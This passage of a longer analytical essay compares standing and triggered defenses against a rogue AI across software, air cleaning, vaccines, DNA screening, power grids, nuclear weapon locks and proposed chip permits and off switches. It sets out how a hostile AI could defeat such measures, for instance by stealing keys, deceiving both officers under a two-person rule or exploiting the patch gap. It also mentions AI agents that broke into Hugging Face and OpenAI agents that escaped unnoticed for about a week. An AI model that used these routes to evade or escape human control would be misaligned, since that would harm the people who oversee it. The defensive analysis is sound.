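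Antivirus software is a triggered measure that blocks only the programs it recognizes as malicious, so somebody must already have found the program and the antivirus company must have sent its customers a description. An approved list is a standing measure that lets a computer run only the programs its owner has chosen. It blocks everything else, including new malicious programs. The list can still fail if an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program, because the attacker may not need to install anything.

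Many triggered defenses are automatic. Some accounts, for example, lock after three wrong passwords, which also lets anyone lock the owner out on purpose. Denning and Strawser accept automatic responses because some attacks, such as one meant to make a power generator explode, are too fast for people to respond to. They oppose automation where a mistake could do great harm, for example by blocking traffic that a life-support system needs. Automatic missile batteries involve the same tradeoff between speed and human supervision.

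| Measure | Active or passive | Standing or triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, password check, approved list of programs | Passive | Standing |
| Fixed firewall rule, removal of unneeded services | Passive | Standing |
| Memory-safe code, formally verified code | Passive | Standing |
| One-way link, permanent disconnection | Passive | Standing |
| Offline backup | Passive | The copy is standing; restoring it is triggered |
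| Intrusion detection | Passive, though the Defense Department differs | Triggered |
| Patching | Passive | Triggered until the owner has installed the patch |
| Honeypot | Active to Denning and Strawser, passive by air doctrine | Standing as a distraction, triggered as an alarm |
| Account lockout, antivirus software, firewall that rewrites its rules | At least partly active | Triggered, usually without people |
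| Botnet takedown | Active | Triggered by people |

### Removing and disconnecting

Removing unneeded software protects a computer because attackers can't exploit code that isn't there. Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of flaws that its AI models have found in open-source software. One is in Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, in code that handles a protocol for searching library catalogs. Hardly any Wireshark users need that code, and anyone who had removed it would have been safe from the flaw before anyone knew about it. Removal doesn't protect the programs an owner still needs, and a later update may bring the old code back.

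Blocking an unused port with a firewall protects less than removing the program that listens on it. The firewall is itself software and may have flaws, and an intruder already inside the network may be able to bypass it.

A one-way link protects a computer that has to send data out. Suppose a power company wants to see a plant's turbine readings at its head office. It runs an optical fiber between the two, with a light source at the plant and a sensor at the head office. The plant's end has nothing that can receive light, so no software flaw lets an outsider send a command back through the fiber. Confidence in this protection comes more from physics than from trials. But the link doesn't keep the readings secret, and the plant still needs some other way to receive software updates. If the company reverses the link, the plant's secrets stay in but malicious software can get in too.

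Complete disconnection has the same weakness, because people still have to move data. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran, although their control computers weren't on the internet. It could spread on USB sticks. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), US military systems typically restrict USB devices, but one unmanned helicopter had a USB port for storing flight data, and hackers testing its security used the port to deliver a virus.

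Disconnecting machines is a standing measure only if it is done before an attack. During an attack it is a triggered measure, and the players in RAND's exercise didn't know which machines to unplug first.

An offline backup is a copy of data that no network can reach. In June 2017, the destructive program NotPetya wiped computers across the Danish shipping company Maersk. About 150 servers held the directory of the company's users and their access rights. They copied the directory to one another, so losing any one of them would hardly have mattered, but the attack wiped every one that was online. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack, and Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy. The other copies were in many places, but because they shared a network, they were about as exposed to attack as aircraft parked in a single group.

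People have to restore a backup, but as with runway repair, they can start late and still do some good. Restoring it doesn't retrieve stolen data or undo physical damage. A copy made after the intruder got in may also contain the intruder's program. An owner who keeps each backup for a week and discovers an intrusion a month after it began has no clean copy.

### Memory-safe code

Most operating systems are written in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory by hand. If a programmer forgets to limit the length of an incoming message, a long message can spill into neighboring memory, where an attacker may be able to plant instructions. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such errors. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many kinds of unsafe code, and the finished program stops instead of writing past the end of a block of memory.

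Google uses Rust for much of the new code in Android, its phone operating system. Memory errors made up less than 20 percent of Android's new flaws for the first time in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025), down from 76 percent in 2019 (Privacy Guides, *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related*, 2025). The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the lower share does not just reflect an increase in other flaws.

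Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory errors per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure rests on a single error in about five million lines, which developers caught before release, and researchers have had less time to search Rust code because it is newer. If they had missed 99 errors for every one they found, the rate for Rust would still be only a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++. About 4 percent of the Rust code is in sections where programmers have switched off some of the checks, usually because the code deals directly with hardware.

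Protecting software by writing it in Rust may save money, unlike building concrete shelters. Google's programmers spend about 25 percent less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and they undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often.

Memory safety doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks 442 published flaws whose discovery it attributes to Anthropic, and reports that attackers had exploited two of them. One lets a stranger read the database of Ghost, a publishing program, by slipping database commands into a request. Ghost's developers wrote it in JavaScript, which is already memory-safe, so rewriting it in Rust wouldn't have helped.

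Google uses Rust for new code rather than trying to rewrite everything. According to Privacy Guides' summary of Google's reasoning, this does the most good because old code has far fewer flaws than new code. That was reasonable when people were the ones searching for flaws, but AI models have since begun to search old code too.

### Verified code and the DARPA helicopter

Memory-safe languages make one kind of error rare, while a formal proof can show that a program contains no errors of a specified kind. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to a computer's memory and devices. Its developers produced a computer-checked proof that its 10,000 lines of code meet a precise specification. They also proved that a program running on seL4 can never gain more access than the owner's policy allows, or change data that the policy forbids it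 to change.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this approach on aircraft. According to *HACMS*, the agency's account of the program, a "red team" of professional hackers first took over a small quadcopter and Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Engineers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, divided its mission computer into sealed compartments, and rebuilt the helicopter the same way. The red team attacked the new version for six weeks without success. It was then given access to the compartment that ran the helicopter's camera but couldn't break out of it.

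*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes the final test, in February 2017, when the helicopter flew with people aboard while under attack. The red team had all the code and documentation and complete control of the camera compartment, and a virus came in on the USB stick. The attack disrupted some subsystems but not the flight. Nobody had to notice the intrusion to protect the flight, because the compartment was already isolated, much as revetments separate parked aircraft.

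The quadcopter also withstood hackers at DEF CON, a security conference. In a demonstration, attackers got into a version running ordinary software through its camera, overwrote its encryption keys and flew it back to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. They couldn't do this to the verified version.

DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera compartment, but the developers are more cautious. They proved properties of the kernel and of how it sets up the compartments, but they write that the connection between these proofs and the security of the whole aircraft "remains informal". The camera ran on ordinary Linux, which the developers expected to have flaws. Other parts were written in a memory-safe language but not fully proved correct.

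The developers also say they didn't try to stop an attacker from jamming the radio or flooding it with traffic. Their proofs don't cover timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. They assumed that the encryption worked, that nobody could guess the key and that the hardware behaved as its makers described.

Even a correct program can obey a harmful instruction. The autopilot checked that each message came from an authorized sender and followed the proper format. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this protects only against malformed messages, and describes an attack that threatens aircraft built this way. Someone who has stolen an authorized sender's key could presumably send a correctly formatted command to fly into a hill.

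The method suits systems whose safety comes from keeping parts separate. The developers expect it to help less when safety depends on many large programs all working correctly, as it does in most offices and hospitals.

### The race to patch

Once an owner has installed a patch, which is a correction to a program, it is a standing measure against the flaw it fixes. But someone has to find the flaw and write, release and install the patch before an attacker uses the flaw, so defenders can't set their own schedule as the owner of a shelter can when inspecting its doors.

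Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, calls the period before everyone has installed a patch the "patch gap". The researchers gave Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a set of flaws that software makers had already disclosed. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, it produced working attacks for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes, for less than $2,000 each. Expert hackers would have needed weeks. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be attacked, so an owner who used those ratings to decide what to patch first would have put off patching flaws that the model could exploit.

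Owners are much slower. In October 2026 the ratings firm Moody's found that owners typically take three months to patch exploited flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An organization that updates 99 percent of its 10,000 computers on the first day still leaves 100 vulnerable, and an attacker may need only one.

Meanwhile, the number of flaws that software makers and researchers disclose each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research reported in *Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). VulnCheck counted 93,450 flaws for the year by early November. Microsoft's monthly release of fixes covered about 100 flaws before June and 1,415 in October. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI finds let an attacker run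 programs remotely on the victim's computer.

Attackers have so far exploited relatively few of the newly published flaws. Published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited rose only 37 percent, according to figures from the network company Cisco reported in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. These figures are reassuring about today's attackers, who have limited staff and little use for thousands of ways in, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that could run many copies and try every flaw against every target.

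Fixes for software flaws haven't kept up with discoveries. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its strongest models so they can find flaws before attackers do. By November 2 the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629. VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September.

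The lower figure is probably out of date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the two counts in September, when Anthropic's own total was 421 and the ledger's was 202. Over the next two months, Anthropic's total rose by about 200 and the ledger's rose by 15. Neither count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Even Anthropic's total of 629 is only about one in eight of the reported flaws, and some owners may not have installed the patches.

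Human review is the bottleneck in using AI models to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the models produce findings faster than its staff and contractors can check them. Anthropic now sends some reports unchecked to maintainers who ask for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and analyzed 34. Of those, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

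AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The work began in May 2026, and AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

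Cisco's researchers expect the number of vulnerability disclosures to level off once AI has worked through the old code. Defenders could then have fewer patches to install, provided that programmers don't add new flaws as quickly.

### An attacker that finds flaws faster than people

Suppose a system has *n* exploitable flaws and an attacker has a probability *p* of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is

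1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

According to Anthropic, AI models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in real software, rose from under 20 percent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. A hidden flaw in a real target may be harder to find, but the figure is a useful illustration.

| Exploitable flaws in the system | Attacker who finds each with a 1% chance | Attacker who finds each with an 85% chance |
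|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost certain to get in | almost certain to get in |
| 10 | 10% | almost certain to get in |
| 1 | 1% | 85% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Reducing a thousand flaws to one nearly stops a weaker attacker but barely hinders a stronger one. Against an AI that finds most flaws, the safest measures therefore leave none to find. Removing code removes its flaws, and a fiber without a return path gives an attacker no software to work on. Verified code comes close, because no input can make it break a property that its developers have proved.

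Memory-safe code protects better than the table suggests if an attacker has to get through several barriers. At Android's estimated rate of 0.2 memory errors per million lines, a million-line program has about a one in six chance of containing an error that the stronger attacker finds. If the attacker had to get through three such programs, all three would fail about four times in a thousand. This estimate counts only memory errors and assumes that the three programs don't share code. If each program had a logic error, the same attacker would get through all three more than half the time.

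Patching, intrusion detection and antivirus software are the defenses most vulnerable to a faster attacker, because they require defenders to learn about a flaw or an attack and respond in time. Automatic updates speed up the response, but if an AI finds a flaw first and keeps it secret, defenders have nothing to patch. The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared a new method with each other within hours, and few organizations install patches that quickly.

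Stronger defenses such as formal verification, encryption and air gaps also have weak points that an AI could exploit. It could attack the hardware that a proof of a program's correctness depends on, steal an encryption key, or wait for a technician to carry a USB stick across an air gap. Encryption also depends on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, although decades of failed attempts to solve them efficiently suggest they are. It is disputed how much an AI far more capable than people could achieve by exploiting these weaknesses.

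Owners also have to keep these measures intact. An employee may reconnect an isolated machine to make a repair easier, or an administrator may turn a removed service back on. A proof covers only the version of the program that its developers checked, so they have to update the proof when they change the code.

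## Which physical and biological defenses work without a timely decision

Outside computer networks, a rogue AI would need something physical to do harm with, such as a virus, a power plant, a weapon or more chips to run on. The three questions in the test for standing measures apply to defenses against all of these. It also helps to ask when the last human decision is made, since some triggered defenses are automatic.

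### Cleaning the air

An air filter that runs all day is a standing measure that removes virus from a room whether or not anyone knows that a visitor is ill. It works as well on an AI-designed virus as on ordinary flu. One manufacturer showed in a laboratory that its filter removed more than 99 percent of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes, but showing that filters keep people healthy is much harder.

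*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in 91 English care homes. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and common rooms averaged 0.99 respiratory infections in a winter, against 1.04 for residents without them. After adjustment for differences between the homes, the ratio was 0.92 (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). The filters may therefore have prevented anywhere from none to about a third of the infections.

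Some air quality researchers blame the way the homes used the filters. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard said the devices might have been on only a fifth of the time. That seems unlikely, because the median filter was in use on 97 percent of days, although these figures came from the homes' own staff. Allen's other criticism, that the filters were too weak, is more convincing. To keep the noise down, the bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting, which cleans 60 cubic meters of air an hour. A 15-square-meter bedroom with a 2.4-meter ceiling holds 36 cubic meters of air, so the filter would clean all of it about 1.7 times an hour, while American public health guidance recommends five.

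The amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the total rate of cleaning. If ventilation already replaces the air in such a room twice an hour, a filter that adds 1.7 air changes an hour leaves 2 ÷ 3.7, or 54 percent, of the virus, and one that adds five leaves 2 ÷ 7, or 29 percent. But a filter doesn't stop a virus from spreading by touch or from a cough at close range, and Hay and colleagues know of no data on how much each route contributes. If room air accounted for half of all infections, a perfect filter could prevent at most half.

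Far-ultraviolet lamps disinfect the air with light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, which damages viruses but barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes. People can therefore stay in the room while the lamps are on, according to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, a 2025 review.

Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared ten Danish care homes without far-UVC lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. The home with lamps only in the common rooms had 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections than the homes without lamps. The home with lamps in both had 31 percent fewer, a difference that could be chance. More light is unlikely to protect people less, so something other than the lamps probably contributed.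 Of the two homes with lamps, the one with fewer infections cleaned its common rooms daily and the other weekly. The count included urinary infections, which cleaner air would hardly prevent. The researchers, whose affiliations include the company that makes the lamps, call the results preliminary.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect from a different kind of ultraviolet device. In this randomized Australian trial, researchers switched the devices on and off in alternating periods in eight areas of four care homes. Staff recorded 227 infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. The ratio was 0.91, and its confidence interval included 1, which would mean no effect. A further analysis of the trend over all 110 weeks found 12.2 percent fewer infections a week, but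 the researchers added it only after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial. Another Australian trial, described in the Victorian Department of Health's *ELUCIDAR study*, was due to run until November 2026.

Equipment that cleans the air needs a little upkeep. A portable filter like those in the English trial costs about £240, and someone has to replace its filter every year for £62. One resident would turn off whichever filter was nearest because he disliked using the electricity, and the Danish researchers found a few lamps unplugged. Far-ultraviolet light also forms ozone, which reacts with other gases in the room to make fine particles. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this in a small conference room. The ozone and particles matter more the longer the lamps run.

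### Masks, vaccines and warnings

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenses like these would make it hard for an AI to wipe out humanity with biological weapons. He roughly estimates that better air quality would cut transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, telling infected people at once to quarantine would cut it threefold, and generally strengthening people's immune systems would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18.

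In a population without immunity, one measles patient infects about 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 brings that down to one or fewer, so an outbreak would die out. But Buterin's estimate includes a triggered measure, testing followed by quarantine. He calls the testing "passive" because people wouldn't have to ask for a test, yet a device has to detect the infection and the infected person has to stay home. Without quarantine, the factor falls to six, so each measles patient would infect two or three others and the disease would keep spreading. A flu strain whose patients infect two others each would still die out.

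The fourfold cut from better air is also far more than either randomized trial found. Those trials used modest equipment in a few rooms, so they can't rule out a larger effect from strong equipment in every building. Buterin thinks an advanced AI economy could install that equipment quickly. He also lists conditions, including that the hostile AI can't hack every country's defenses at once. Networked filters and lamps could be hacked too.

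A mask is a standing measure only for someone who is already wearing it, such as a nurse who puts one on for every shift. Everyone else has to learn of an outbreak, get a mask and decide to put it on. If the mask is in a government warehouse, an official also has to release it and somebody has to deliver it. The US national stockpile gave out most of its high-filtration masks in the 2009 flu pandemic. The government never fully replaced them, and hospitals ran short when covid arrived in 2020. An undistributed stockpile protects people only if officials act in time, although stockpiles often count as resilience.

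Vaccination before an outbreak requires no decision once the virus arrives. It is technically still triggered, because the immune system has to recognize the virus and respond. Like antivirus software, a vaccine can miss a threat that differs too much from the one it was designed for, and an AI could design a virus to evade it in this way. Vaccination after an outbreak begins can match the new virus, but it depends on a long series of decisions. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid virus in January 2020, and the first large vaccination campaigns in Western countries began that December.

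Pathogen monitoring, such as looking for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, doesn't prevent infections by itself, but it gives people a reason to act sooner. Buterin doubts that a biological weapon designed to spread unnoticed could reach the whole world without setting off alarms if monitoring were widespread. He may be right, but an alarm doesn't guarantee a quick response. Health authorities around the world learned of the first cluster of covid cases on the last day of 2019, and most European governments didn't order lockdowns until March.

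DNA screening acts earlier, on the attacker's supplies. Companies that make DNA to order can use software to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. The answer to all three questions in the test is yes for screening, because the software has to detect a suspicious order, identify it and then hold it. It can do this without a person, although a company may ask an employee to check the customer before refusing. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) places screening among the measures that need no AI and take effect before a hostile AI makes its first move. That is true of installing the software, but whether it stops a particular order depends on what it recognizes.

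Screening also fails if an attacker buys from a company that doesn't screen, or splits an order among several companies. In 2025 Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign known toxins and found that some screening programs missed many of the altered sequences. The makers updated their programs, which, like antivirus software, need continual updates.

### Machines, power and supplies

A mechanical interlock links the parts of a machine so that it can't enter a dangerous state. The designers of the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, replaced the hardware interlocks of earlier models with software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Engineers later found one of the same software errors in the older Therac-20, whose interlocks had kept it from harming anyone.

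An interlock is a standing measure, and it would work equally well whether the dangerous command came from an AI or a programming mistake. A pressure relief valve is a triggered measure, because steam has to push it open, but it needs no software or person. Both need inspection, since valves corrode and workers sometimes disable interlocks that slow them down. They also prevent only the accidents their designers foresaw. An AI controlling a water plant might still do harm by running pumps at the wrong time, even if it kept every pump within its normal limits.

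In 2017 hackers got into a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, the computers that shut the plant down if something goes wrong. Each controller had a standing defense, a physical key switch that could block changes to its program, but the staff had left the switches in the position that allowed changes.

Manual operation limits how long an attack can keep a machine out of service. In December 2015 hackers opened circuit breakers at about 30 Ukrainian substations and cut off power to some 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Like runway repair, this is a triggered measure that is still useful if it starts late. But it needs hand controls and workers who remember how to use them, and companies tend to get rid of both when they automate a plant.

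Splitting a power grid into parts can limit damage, and if engineers build the parts separately, the separation is always in place. Québec connects to its neighbors through equipment that keeps many disturbances from crossing, and it kept its power in August 2003 when a blackout hit about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Separation also limits the help a region can get from its neighbors. In February 2021 Texas, whose grid has only small links to the rest of the country, couldn't import enough electricity during a freeze, and more than 200 people died.

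Most grids instead split automatically when instruments detect trouble. In November 2006 the European grid broke into three parts. Equipment in the western part cut off millions of households to balance supply and demand, and operators reconnected the three parts in under an hour. In April 2025 automatic equipment disconnected Spain and Portugal from France. Both countries lost power, while the rest of Europe was barely affected. A split protects the part that can balance its own supply and demand, but it depends on instruments and settings that an AI inside a grid operator's network might change.

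Food in a kitchen cupboard is a standing measure for as long as it lasts, and so is a month's supply of insulin in a patient's refrigerator if the refrigerator has power. Regional warehouses hold more, but someone has to open them and organize trucks. Iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid after a nuclear accident, are partly a standing measure in Switzerland, because the authorities send them in advance to every household within 50 kilometers of a nuclear power plant. People still have to take the tablets after an alarm, but nobody has to deliver millions of them in a few hours.

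Gruetzemacher recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and electricity, partly so that a country could survive shutting down its own infrastructure to stop a rogue AI. For accidental loss of control, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, similar to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls. For a hostile AI, he recommends escalation that leaders authorize step by step, because the AI would adapt to the response. Shutdown would therefore still need a decision in the case where people would most want it to be automatic. A good plan saves leaders time in working out what to switch off, but they still have to be convinced that the AI is a threat and that stopping it is worth the damage from a shutdown.

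### Weapons

Since the 1960s the United States has fitted nuclear warheads with locks, called permissive action links, that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. Like a login screen, the lock is a standing measure because it requires a code from everyone and works without detecting an attack. Some versions also have an automatic trigger that disables the weapon after several wrong codes.

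Maintaining a code lock means guarding and changing the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the code that unlocked America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, so that it wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. A lock also doesn't stop an authorized order. An AI wouldn't need to steal the code if it fed a convincing false attack into a warning system, as a training exercise did by accident in 1979, and the President responded by supplying the code.

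Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In a Minuteman control center, two officers have to turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach. The rule guards against an AI that has manipulated one officer, because that officer can't launch alone even if nobody notices the manipulation. If the AI tries to manipulate both officers, the rule helps only if one of them recognizes the deception. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend similar rules for systems that an advanced AI might attack. They also recommend splitting codes so that nobody holds a whole code.

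An AI with a one in ten chance of deceiving any given officer would have a one in a hundred chance of deceiving two only if the attempts were independent, and they probably wouldn't be, since one well-forged order could convince both. The two-person rule also depends on people following procedures on dull days. In August 2007 an American crew mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana after several people skipped checks that would have revealed them, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed.

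Launch systems can be kept permanently separate from outside networks, but they then have the same weaknesses as other disconnected computers. The Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command network until 2019, which made the network slow and hard to maintain, but an attacker on the internet couldn't reach it. Engineers who modernize such a system can easily add connections that nobody examines closely. Disconnection doesn't suit drones, which usually need a radio link. Gruetzemacher's alternative is hardware that rejects any command without cryptographic authorization, which, like a lock, fails if the attacker obtains a key.

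### Limits, switches and permits in AI chips

Chip makers could also build fixed limits, which nobody can later lift, into the chips that an AI needs. One proposal would permanently slow communication between chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could combine enough of them to train a very powerful model. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that engineers are learning to train models over slow connections, and companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) over ordinary internet links. The limit would also do little about a dangerous model that already exists, because each copy could run inside one approved group.

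An off switch depends on people to notice the danger, decide to stop the chips and send a signal that reaches them. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no signal can reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. A rogue AI or its helpers could create those conditions.

Petrie proposes chips that work only while they have a valid permit, which lapses unless someone renews it. If officials are undecided, out of contact or dead, these chips stop when their permits lapse, whereas chips with an ordinary off switch keep running.

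In Petrie's design, a chip contains thousands of small security circuits, each controlling some operation that the chip needs. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues permits. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to an allowance, which shrinks with every operation the circuit performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the operation stops. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Each random number is new, so nobody can reuse an old permit.

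An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits, thousands on every chip, without breaking the parts of the chip those circuits control. Attackers normally need to find only one gap in a defense. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about half a percent of a leading AI chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that someone could deliver the permit on a physical drive rather than over the internet. It also suggests adding permits to existing chips by updating their built-in software, which would be faster than designing new chips but, Petrie warns, more vulnerable to physical attack. In another version, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, chips shut down or run at reduced capacity after a set amount of work, until the operator gets a new permit. *Toward a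 Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the same idea as a pause button that governments could use to halt AI development.

By the test, a lapsing permit is a standing measure, because the chips stop without anyone having to detect, identify or do anything after an attack begins. But they stop only after a delay. If permits last seven days and an attack begins at a random moment, the chips run for another three and a half days on average. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread a new method among themselves within hours. Shorter permits would reduce the delay, but a shorter break in the link to the authority would then be enough to stop chips unintentionally. Petrie suggests permits that last for days, to leave time to repair the link.

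Officials who had to renew permits for millions of chips every week would probably automate the renewals. The chips would then keep running until somebody noticed a problem and stopped the process, so the permit would again depend on a timely decision. OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its agents had escaped, and an authority relying on OpenAI's word would have kept renewing its permits. A lapsing permit therefore works when leaders can't agree or can't get an order through, but to cover an attack that nobody has noticed, the authority would have to renew only on fresh evidence of safety, such as an inspection, and refuse when the evidence was missing.

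The chips that stopped might be doing something vital. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, notes in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that hospitals use its chips in scanners and airports use them in radar tracking, and says that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers". An AI that destroyed every copy of the authority's secret key would permanently disable all the chips, including those that defenders needed. An AI that stole the key could issue itself unlimited permits. Petrie's remedies include keeping backup keys in several places and requiring several parties to sign together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe uses, which would keep the scanners working if designers could define that set well enough.

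None of these restrictions is ready to hold back a rogue AI. Ansari, who rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware, found that off switches and permits that expire still need research and development. He called limits on communication between chips speculative. A two-person rule, which would require several parties to sign before a training run began, is also speculative, and nobody has built a prototype. Some of the components exist. NVIDIA's H100 chip can prove cryptographically what software it started with, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop permits and similar controls, and that widespread use would take another four years. Chips already sold would remain outside the system unless software updates could add permits to them.

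Congress is considering a more modest step, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to reveal whether smugglers have diverted advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the government could choose between methods such as location checks and periodic inspections, and complains that predictable inspections give smugglers time to move the chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends an earlier version, quotes a clause saying that the act doesn't require a kill switch. Even if the bill passes, somebody will have to act on what the checks reveal.

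Rehman wrote in November that negotiators were considering the act for the annual defense bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, and committee members want those in the defense bill too (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico).

In the table, "automatic" means that a measure is triggered but needs no person during the attack.

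| Defense | Acts on | Type | Last human decision | Upkeep | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air filter or far-ultraviolet lamp that stays on | Virus in room air | Standing | Switching it on | New filters or lamps | Too weak; unplugged; infection by touch |
| Mask | Virus the wearer breathes in | Triggered by people | Putting it on | Fresh stock | Late delivery; people don't wear it |
| Vaccine before an outbreak | The person's susceptibility | Automatic | Vaccination | Boosters | Unfamiliar virus |
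| Vaccine after an outbreak begins | The person's susceptibility | Triggered by people | During the outbreak | Laboratories and factories | Arrives too late |
| Pathogen monitoring | People's knowledge | Triggered by people | During the outbreak | Sampling and staff | Nobody acts on the warning |
| DNA order screening | The attacker's supplies | Automatic, sometimes with human review | Setting the rules, or reviewing an order | Updated lists | Disguised sequence; company that doesn't screen |
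| Mechanical interlock | What a machine can do | Standing | Design | Inspection | Workers disable it; unforeseen harm |
| Manual operation | Length of an outage | Triggered by people | After the attack | Hand controls and training | Too few trained workers |
| Permanently separate grid | Spread of a blackout | Standing | Construction | Few links to neighbors | No help from outside |
| Grid that splits when trouble starts | Spread of a blackout | Automatic | Choosing the settings | Testing | Part without enough power goes dark |
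| Food and medicine at home | Dependence on deliveries | Standing | Buying them | Replacing old stock | Runs out |
| Central stockpile | Shortages | Triggered by people | Release and delivery | Replacing old stock | Arrives too late |
| Shutdown plan | The AI's power and networks | Triggered by people | During the attack | Drills | Leaders hesitate |
| Coded lock on a warhead | Unauthorized use | Standing | Setting the code | Guarding the code | Stolen code; authorized order based on false data |
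| Two-person rule | Misuse by one person | Standing if the AI deceives only one | Adopting the rule | Strict procedure | Both people deceived |
| Launch system off outside networks | Remote access | Standing | Disconnection | Checking for new links | Insider; careless modernization |
| Fixed limit in a chip (proposed) | Size of training runs | Standing | Design | Almost none | Better training methods; existing models |
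| Chip off switch (proposed) | Chips in use | Triggered by people | During the attack | Secure keys and links | Signal comes late or never arrives |
| Lapsing chip permit (proposed) | Chips in use | Standing, after a delay | Last renewal | Secure keys and regular renewal | Automatic renewal; stolen key; older chips |

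## The argument for relying on passive defense against a rogue AI

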